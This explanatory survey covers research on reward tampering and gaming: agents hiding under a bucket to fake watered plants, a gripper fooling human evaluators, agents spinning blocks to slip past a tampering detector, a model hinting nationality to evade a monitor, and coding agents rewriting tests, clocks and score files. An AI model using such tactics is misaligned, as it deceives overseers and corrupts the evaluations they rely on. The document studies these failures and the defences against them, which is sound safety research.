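Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, argued that minimising surprise can be useful when the world will not leave the agent alone. Their agent keeps a statistical model p of the states it has seen so far in an episode, and its reward for the next state s is

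r = log p(s).

Familiar states therefore give more reward. The agent also has access to the model's current parameters, so it can plan to make a state familiar by returning to it often. The standard reply to the dark-room problem fails when the model adapts to experience, as this one does.

In Tetris, however, new blocks keep falling, and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. An agent with only this reward learned to play almost perfectly, without losing a game, and did about as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty and therefore familiar. Two novelty-seeking agents, one using random network distillation and the other inverse-dynamics features, built ever more varied piles of blocks and got worse over time.

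The surprise-minimising agent also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. With the same reward, a simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Novelty-seeking versions jumped off, because falling can happen in many different ways and so provides a lot of novelty.

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visit. The table gives the entropy of each agent's states minus that of an agent acting at random. If the sum of the two differences is negative, an agent can remove more disorder than it can add.

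| Environment | Novelty-seeker | Surprise-minimiser | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The researchers expected their agent to do well in environments like the first two and badly in most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts. In such games an agent can keep surprise low by doing very little, as in the dark room. The experiments therefore support the reward only where staying safe also keeps surprise low, and the researchers chose their main environments to have this property.

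Minimising surprise also gave the agent little reason to explore. In a haunted-house maze, enemies chase the agent until it finds a safe room behind doors that move between episodes. The agent found the room reliably only after the researchers added a novelty reward for rarely visited states. It then learned to accept more surprise early on so that it would face much less later. The humanoid on a treadmill also needed a novelty reward to develop a good walk. The two rewards can coexist because novelty depends on everything the agent has seen in training, whereas surprise depends only on the current episode.

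A designer can give the agent a goal by starting its model with chosen states. When the researchers loaded the model with an image of a checkerboard pattern on a Tetris board, the agent arranged its blocks to match. This puts into practice the built-in expectations described in the reply to the dark-room problem, with the designer supplying them.

Berseth and colleagues acknowledged that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which observations the model includes, because anything left out cannot surprise the agent. Their theory assumes the agent sees the whole state, so it does not cover an agent that can choose what to leave out by closing its eyes.

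### What curiosity would require of a language agent

Researchers have begun to describe language-model agents as curious too. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that most of these systems only vary their outputs. Making a model's answers more random, or searching over many of them, changes how the system samples from fixed probabilities but doesn't improve its predictions about the world. They would call a system curious only if it met four requirements, and they suggest a behavioural test for each.

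| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions | Score predictions made before acting against what happens |
| Improve the predictions through current observations | Errors on new cases fall more than for an agent denied those observations |
| Choose actions for what they are expected to teach | Between equally useful actions, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so without its curiosity signal |
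| Keep the improvement beyond the context window, the text a model can use at once | Accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the stored memory as well |

A fifth requirement, that the agent chooses its own questions, applies only to open-ended research. The first requirement excludes bonuses for a model's uncertainty about its own text, because they depend on the model's output and can rise without any contact with the environment. These bonuses are related to the confidence rewards used to train some language models.

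One objection is that a language model already learns within a conversation, because its predictions improve as evidence accumulates in the context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two requirements but deny that it meets the others, since nothing makes the model choose actions in order to learn, and the improvement is lost when the text is removed from the context. The third test may be too strict. If an agent fixing a bug runs an experiment because it has reasoned that it needs the result, it has no separate curiosity signal to remove.

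The requirements also allow rewards that an agent can raise by watching random television channels. Read literally, the third requirement excludes such rewards, since watching random channels doesn't improve predictions. But Amayuelas and colleagues allow designers to measure expected improvement by prediction error. WorldLLM, one of their examples of a system that meets all four requirements, got its best results with that measure. Its learning-progress version did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

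## Small trained agents that blind or avoid their sensors

An ideal agent uses the delusion box because it can predict what the box will do. Most agents that people train plan much less, so they learn to blind a sensor only if they happen to do it during training and doing so raises their reward. Experiments in small simulated worlds show that agents readily learn this.

### A bucket that waters every tomato

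*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden performance score. In one, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The visible reward is the number of plants that look watered, while the hidden score counts the plants that really are watered. If the agent steps onto the one tile that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered.

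An agent that stays under the bucket gets the maximum visible reward at every step. An agent that waters the plants cannot match this for long, because plants dry out while it is elsewhere. While the agent stays under the bucket, the real plants dry out. If every plant starts out watered, the expected share still watered at the end of a 100-step episode is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. Rainbow estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Neither uses a model of the garden to plan. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million steps from 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C is unstable.

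Both algorithms reached a high visible reward but a poor hidden score. The paper plots these scores as curves without stating final values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The researchers had to tune both algorithms quite a lot to get them to maximise even the visible reward, which in this grid meant leaving the garden dry.

The test is arguably unfair, since nothing in the reward distinguishes a bucket from a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Leike and colleagues raised this objection and said the unfairness was deliberate. Real designers will also write rewards with loopholes, and an agent might learn what they meant in other ways, such as asking for feedback on situations it is not in. The agent that Opryshko and colleagues tested also needed outside information to avoid the bucket.

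### A gripper in front of the camera

The bucket changes what the agent sees. A simulated robot hand from the same year changed what its human evaluators saw.

Its training method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People choose between pairs of short video clips, and the agent trains on a reward function fitted to their choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

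OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The trick worked only because the evaluators saw flat images, in which they could not easily judge how far the gripper was from the object. Like the driver-installing agent that Lang and colleagues described, the robot could learn this without knowing that anyone was watching.

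The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem. A fix like this gives evaluators better evidence, but someone first has to notice that the evidence is misleading.

### Rewards stored in blocks

In most simulators, the agent cannot tamper with the channel that carries its reward. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to remove this protection. In its 3D world, the agent's reward exists only as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw.

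A program writes each reward by placing the offset block at a distance equal to the reward from where the base block originally stood. The agent then reads the current distance between the two blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts only one reading, since the program repositions it at the next step, but moving the base corrupts every later reading. For example, if the agent pushes the base five units away from the offset block, it reads a reward of 1 as 6 and a reward of 0 as 5 from then on.

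In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested agents on an apple-collecting task. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

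A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent with a secure reward channel earned 14.8. It also moved the blocks enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since it had nothing to gain.

The researchers also tried to detect and punish tampering. They trained a network to recognise it, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network did so, and ended the episode if the network was more than 50% sure. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a separate agent. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

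### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, which changes training in two ways. First, the evaluator gives approval, a judgement of how good an action is given its long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step without adding up later rewards. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the evaluator about the other, and training updates the policy based on the evaluator's answer.

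Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The evaluator's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, an agent that currently chooses each action half the time faces four equally likely cases:

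| Action carried out | Action asked about | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

The average feedback is 6 for questions about working and 5 for questions about tampering. The extra 10 is equally likely to be added to the feedback for either question, so working still averages 1 more than tampering, which is the true difference. More generally, if the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, and the gap is still 1.

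Uesato and colleagues proved that, for corruption of this kind, the average policy-gradient update is the same as without corruption. The evaluator does not have to recognise tampering. However, individual updates are noisier. In their example, feedback ranges from 0 to 11, although the true approval is always 0 or 1.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount of feedback whatever the question is. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only on questions about those actions. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, those answers would average 10p, while answers about working would average 1. Training would favour tampering if p were above 0.1 and working if p were below it. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may remain safe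 as long as such actions are rare.

The method also needs an evaluator who can foresee the consequences of actions the agent never takes. In the experiment, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward channel, not from a person. The table gives results for the apple task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
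| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval as feedback produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to walk over to the blocks, but it throws any block it passes on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced the rate to that of the secure agent. The approval agents had better information than the standard agent because their evaluator already knew how to do the task, so the fairest test of decoupling is to compare each approval agent with its decoupled version.

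The results for the approval agents are averages over only two seeds, although the tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between seeds. The blocks in REALab do not have to satisfy the assumption about equal corruption, so the method's success there goes somewhat beyond what the proof guarantees.

### Blocking a camera to score twice

In the apple task, an agent can throw a block and get a higher reward almost at once. Other kinds of tampering take several steps to raise the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies one in a world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent on a four-by-four grid should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent gets 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that doesn't tamper with the camera can score only once.

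The agent can earn a higher visible return by pushing one box into the camera's line of sight, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the box that was blocking the camera. If the honest route takes 6 steps and the dishonest one 15 (both made-up numbers), the visible returns are 0.94 and 1.85. The hidden score gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, so ignoring the step penalty, it is 1 for the honest route and 0 for the dishonest one.

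Moving the first box in front of the camera earns nothing by itself. An ordinary agent learns to do it because training credits earlier actions with the rewards that follow them. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), removes this credit. At each step the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r_MONA = r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. If the overseer sees no use in pushing a box towards the camera, the push gets low approval, and the second reward that it makes possible cannot make up for this. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the push is part of a trick.

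In the experiment, the approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. The researchers sometimes added noise to this approval, and they also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimises. With accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box when the horizon was one step, but blocked the camera when the horizon was long. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. A designer who doesn't know how complicated the available tricks are would have to choose a cautious horizon.

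MONA also worked with a small neural network and PPO, a common policy-gradient method. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent ended up exploiting the blocked camera in 91.5% of cases and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never exploited the blocked camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. To test whether MONA only kept the agent from discovering the trick, the researchers used it to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and that agent learned to stop.

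### What approval can and cannot replace

Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two-step tasks. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the code passed them, but not on how much of the problem the tests covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then code that always returned the answer to that test. With MONA and the same rewards for each step, the model wrote more varied tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

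The protection can fail, as a second task showed. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. When the researchers based their approval of a summary on the decision a frozen model made after reading it, the trained model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The frozen model responded to the hint, so the approval rewarded it. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks useful in advance, without information about its outcome.

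Relying on an overseer's approval limits what a MONA agent can learn. In the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, one of AlphaGo's moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who considered it a blunder would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval is the value function of an expert's policy, a perfectly optimised MONA agent gets at least as much expected reward as the expert. It will usually get less than an agent that optimises over the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and to keep MONA for more capable ones.

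MONA also does not protect against tricks that raise the reward within a single step. In the tomato garden, stepping under the bucket raises the visible reward immediately, so the overseer's disapproval would have to outweigh that reward.

In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another did the same for the trick, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

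Most of these were single runs with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent failing at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training might produce an agent that does the job or one that blocks the camera, so it is still unclear whether a learned overseer is good enough.

### Agents that must act to see their reward

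The agents described so far raised their observed reward. An agent may also be able to prevent its reward from being observed, and what it learns then depends on how the algorithm treats the missing reward.

In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can take a shortcut to its goal across a yellow tile. It loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. A hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away, because they received no penalty then.

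In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced a framework for such problems, the monitored Markov decision process. It separates the task from a monitor that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The reward still counts when the agent can't see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. The monitor can have its own rewards, such as a penalty for asking to see the result.

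Suppose an agent can keep its monitor on, with a penalty of 0.2 per step, or switch it off with no penalty. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The table shows which setting looks better to the agent under four ways of filling in a reward it did not see. The brackets give the apparent reward per step, first with the monitor on and then with it off.

| Value used for an unseen reward | Job truly worth 1 | Job truly worth −1 |
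|---|---|---|
| Zero | On (0.8, 0) | Off (−1.2, 0) |
| The highest possible | Off (0.8, 1) | Off (−1.2, 1) |
| The lowest possible | On (0.8, −1) | Off (−1.2, −1) |
| An accurate estimate from monitored steps | Off (0.8, 1) | Off (−1.2, −1) |

Filling in zeros for unmeasured rewards teaches the agent to accept a penalty for being monitored when it does well and to avoid monitoring when it does badly. It also makes an unmeasured harmful job look harmless. Filling in the highest possible value is worse, because the harmful job then looks excellent. With an accurate estimate, the agent also switches the monitor off, but only to avoid the monitoring penalty, because a harmful job still looks harmful.

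To form such an estimate, the agent must at some point give up some reward to make an observation. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they treat anything untried as if it were very good. Normally the agent corrects this assumption by trying the thing and seeing what it is worth. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a world where this correction fails. The agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that turns on a monitor. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, takes the nearer one and sees no reward, so it has no reason to revise its assumption. Penalising each step according to the distance from the large coin doesn't help either, since taking the small coin ends the penalties sooner. The agent has to press the button first, even though doing so lowers its reward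 in the short run.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the agent can never observe any of its rewards. Such an agent cannot learn its rewards by exploring more, so its designers have to provide that information in some other way.

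## Language models rewarded by their own grades or confidence

A language model that grades its own work can raise its grade just by writing a higher number, whereas the agents in REALab had to move a block to raise the reward they read. Developers let models judge themselves because human judgement and answer keys are expensive and may not exist for the hardest questions. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward.

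### Why a top grade beats an honest one

The first lemma is about agents in general. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In any state, the agent can take an action w that always brings an observed reward of 1. Honest actions bring at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. In every state, w is therefore better than any honest action by at least 1 − r_task.

To prove this, consider an agent that always takes w. It gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can get more. An agent that takes one honest action first gets at most r_task for it and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

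1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task.

The lemma's result follows almost entirely from its assumptions. An action that always gives the maximum reward and is always available must be optimal, and the limit on the reward from honest work only rules out a tie. If the action can become unavailable, the result may reverse. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step, γ is 0.9, and the designers switch the agent off after it takes w once. Then the total discounted reward is 1 for taking w immediately and 8 for always doing honest work. The lemma also describes the optimal policy, which training may not find.

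Self-grading fits the lemma's assumptions well. The model's action consists of an answer and a grade, the reward is the grade, and the model can write a grade of 1 for any question. Since a good answer and nonsense get the same reward when both are graded 1, the lemma predicts inflated grades but not the quality of the answers.

### Summaries that got worse as their grades rose

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The outside score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. An "accuracy" of 0.20 on this task means a modest overlap, not that one summary in five was correct.

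In the control condition, the reward was the outside score. In a second condition, the model also graded each answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the outside score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside scoring, accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, grade inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect training.

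This measure also rises when the summaries get worse. If accuracy was about 0.20 when training ignored the grade, roughly 0.15 of the 0.37 difference came from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades. Worse summaries are to be expected, because the reward no longer favoured good ones and training still adjusted their wording along with the grade.

Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on ambiguous tasks, so the model shifts to the guaranteed reward earlier in training. A simpler explanation is that inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, which leaves less room for it on tasks the model does well.

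Mistral was an exception on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as rewards that add up, but correct answers earned no extra reward in this condition. Mistral more likely kept its existing arithmetic ability, since the reward did not penalize correct answers.

### Taking the grade out of the reward

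Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate the grade. Inflation fell to around zero or below on arithmetic and film reviews, but remained at 0.55 on summarisation, which Africa and Ting call baseline overconfidence. Some of that 0.55 may arise because ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference.

They warn that this separation may not be enough for a model that knows its grades have other effects. Such a model might inflate its grades to gain people's trust, to influence whether a company deploys it, or to affect which data its developers choose for later training. Their experiment does not test this. Another drawback is that the remedy requires an outside score for every training answer, even though self-grading was supposed to make such scores unnecessary.

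### Rewarding a model for being sure

Other methods calculate the reward from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from how often its answers agree with each other, rather than from an outside score or a grade the model writes.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the length of the answer:

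self-certainty = average over positions of KL(U ‖ p),

where p is the model's distribution over the next token, U gives all tokens the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an even split scores 0, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores about 0.51, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores about 1.61.

Researchers reward a model's confidence in the hope that its confident answers are more often correct. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, whereas its own method minimises it. This kind of reward has its own version of the dark room, which is text so predictable that the model is always confident about the next token. The model can get there by concentrating its probabilities on the tokens it already rates most likely, or by writing text that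 is easier to predict.

Which text earns the most reward depends on the formula. If the reward is the product of all the token probabilities, shorter answers score higher. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. If the reward is an average over tokens, the model can raise it by adding tokens that are easy to predict. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that models rewarded with the product wrote overly brief answers, and models rewarded for low average entropy repeated themselves.

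Zhao and colleagues had good results at first. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on the true answers instead raised it to 63.6%. The model's score on a programming test also rose, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the true answers did not improve that score.

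Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 training steps, the model being trained learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This easy text raised the average confidence score per token. For example, if the 100 tokens of an answer score 10 each and 300 added tokens score 20 each, the average rises from 10 to 17.5. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The researchers saw no such exploitation when the model being trained also did the scoring, and concluded that updating the scorer prevents it.

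Later results make this conclusion doubtful. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same 7,500 problems, with each model scoring its own confidence. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500.

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
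| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, low token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The instruct model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, only got worse. The last model, which had extra training in mathematics, kept improving. Qwen3-4B also kept improving here with the entropy reward, but over the same 80 steps its accuracy on a harder competition, AIME 2025, fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

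Zhang and colleagues found that by step 20, the first model's correct answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, while its correct answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289. The model had learned to format its answers properly but had not become better at mathematics. By step 40, only 261 answers were correct in any format.

The models also used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often come where the next step is uncertain. In one example from late in training, a model reduced a long polynomial correctly but added the x terms to get −5x instead of −13x, and gave its answer without checking. Rewarding confidence had made checking less likely, because a sentence that opens with doubt is harder for the model to predict.

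### Rewarding answers for agreeing

With a majority-vote reward, a model answers the same question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the test questions, without the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0%, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to 0.

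He and colleagues worked out what this reward does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward against the current majority, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of a majority answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. He et al. proved that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

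This sharpening would leave a model very sure of its original answers, some right and some wrong, but long training runs have a worse effect. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. The model's accuracy on other tests roughly doubled and reached 75% of what training on true answers achieved. After 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall as the reward jumped, and the model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. In a similar case from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its answer.

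Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer is an optimal policy, because the answers then always agree. This policy resembles the action w in the lemma, which earns 1 in every state. Unlike w, a single answer of "0" earns nothing while most of the other answers are real attempts at the problem. It earns a reward only once "0" is the most common answer, which helps explain why the gains come first.

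On a hard question, an answer may need only a few votes to win. If a model gives 28 different answers and writes "0" four times, "0" wins the vote, and training then makes "0" more likely on other questions too. This would fit a result from Shafayat and colleagues, whose model collapsed sooner on harder problems.

Other studies found similar declines. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared models on mathematics and science. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting brought lasting gains only to models with extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. In another study, He and colleagues tuned five confidence and voting rewards on Qwen3-1.7B and combined the most stable settings, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

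### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority labels can help a model even when they are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of questions. All the questions in a batch change the same parameters, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1 add up to about 10, while a hundred that share a direction add up to 100.

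On five models, the updates from majority labels and true labels pointed in the same direction after correcting for noise. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the update from majority labels raised the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share according to a common rule did.

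Training on true labels still gave better final results than training on majority labels. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail where a model's errors are shared, as with a widespread misconception. A habit of answering "0" is an extreme case of a shared error, so their account fits both the early gains and the later collapse, although they did not study a collapsed model.

### Keeping the answers from collapsing

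Training on small sets of questions is safer. When He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, training was stable with 128 or fewer, but models given 512 or more learned to game the vote. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that once a model answers a small set of questions consistently, the reward and the model both stop changing. The gains in *TTRL* came from small test sets, so they are weaker evidence that long training on large sets would work.

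Shafayat and colleagues also found that stopping training early avoids the collapse, using true answers for 1% of the problems to decide when to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. A third fix was to take the majority labels from the model before training and never update them. This kept training stable, with results similar to the best results from updated labels.

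Freezing the judge therefore helped here, although it failed badly in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Their frozen scorer graded each new answer, so the model could raise its score by adding text. Here the frozen labels were already in place, so nothing the model wrote could change them, and a model that answered "0" to everything would have matched few of them.

*Co-rewarding* makes the vote harder to game by taking the label for each question from the model's answers to a rephrased version, and vice versa. This kept training stable in tests where ordinary voting collapsed. But a model that always answers "0" would still be rewarded, since it gives the same answer to both versions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that such safeguards leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

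A bonus for varied answers can also prevent collapse if it is large enough. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this on a small model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter each. Without a large enough bonus, the model ended up giving the same letter for most questions. In some settings, a bonus that kept a varied model from collapsing was too small to reverse a collapse that had already happened, so adding it late may not work.

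He and colleagues had more success with self-grading. Their models combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged their own solutions under a separate prompt. At around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and the true success rate kept rising. For an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from just over 60% to over 80%. This model may have fared better than those of Africa and Ting because a sum, unlike a summary, is much easier to check than to find. He and colleagues expect better results from checks that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as running a program, although coding agents sometimes alter the tests meant to check them.

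## Coding agents that alter tests, timers and score records

A coding agent can raise its score by interfering with the tests that grade its program, without making the program any better. This is possible because the tests often run on the same computer the agent has been using, and they have to run the agent's code. Running a program and checking its output ought to be more reliable than asking the model to grade itself, but this interference can make the score misleading.

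### How a coding agent gets its score

A coding agent works in a copy of a software project, where it can read and edit files and run commands. When the agent stops, a grading script runs its code and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If the task is to make a program faster, the script also times the program. The script then writes the score to a file or log, which another program reads.

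Suppose a task has ten tests and the agent's program passes six. The agent can get a perfect score by weakening the four tests it fails, by making the test software report every test as passed, or by changing the 6 in the results file to a 10. In a speed task, it can slow down the clock so that a 60-second run is recorded as 6 seconds. Each of these methods replaces an input to the reward. An agent can also leave the tests alone and write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. The tests then accurately report a pass, much as the cleaning robot's camera accurately records it sweeping up the contents of a bin it has tipped over.

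An agent can change its test results even when the test files are protected. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) explains that pytest, a widely used test runner, runs the agent's code and loads files the agent supplies, and either can change the result. Tests can also interfere with each other. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a program that works in two programming languages. Its tests run both versions in the same workspace, so the version that runs first can replace the one that runs second.

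### What METR found in 2025 and 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described this behaviour in a June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one of METR's examples, cited in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a model working on research engineering tasks tricked the scoring software by altering the function that tells a program the time. Houlamy and colleagues report that in other METR tests, one model replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that accepted every submission, and another retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

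METR also tested whether instructions would help. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
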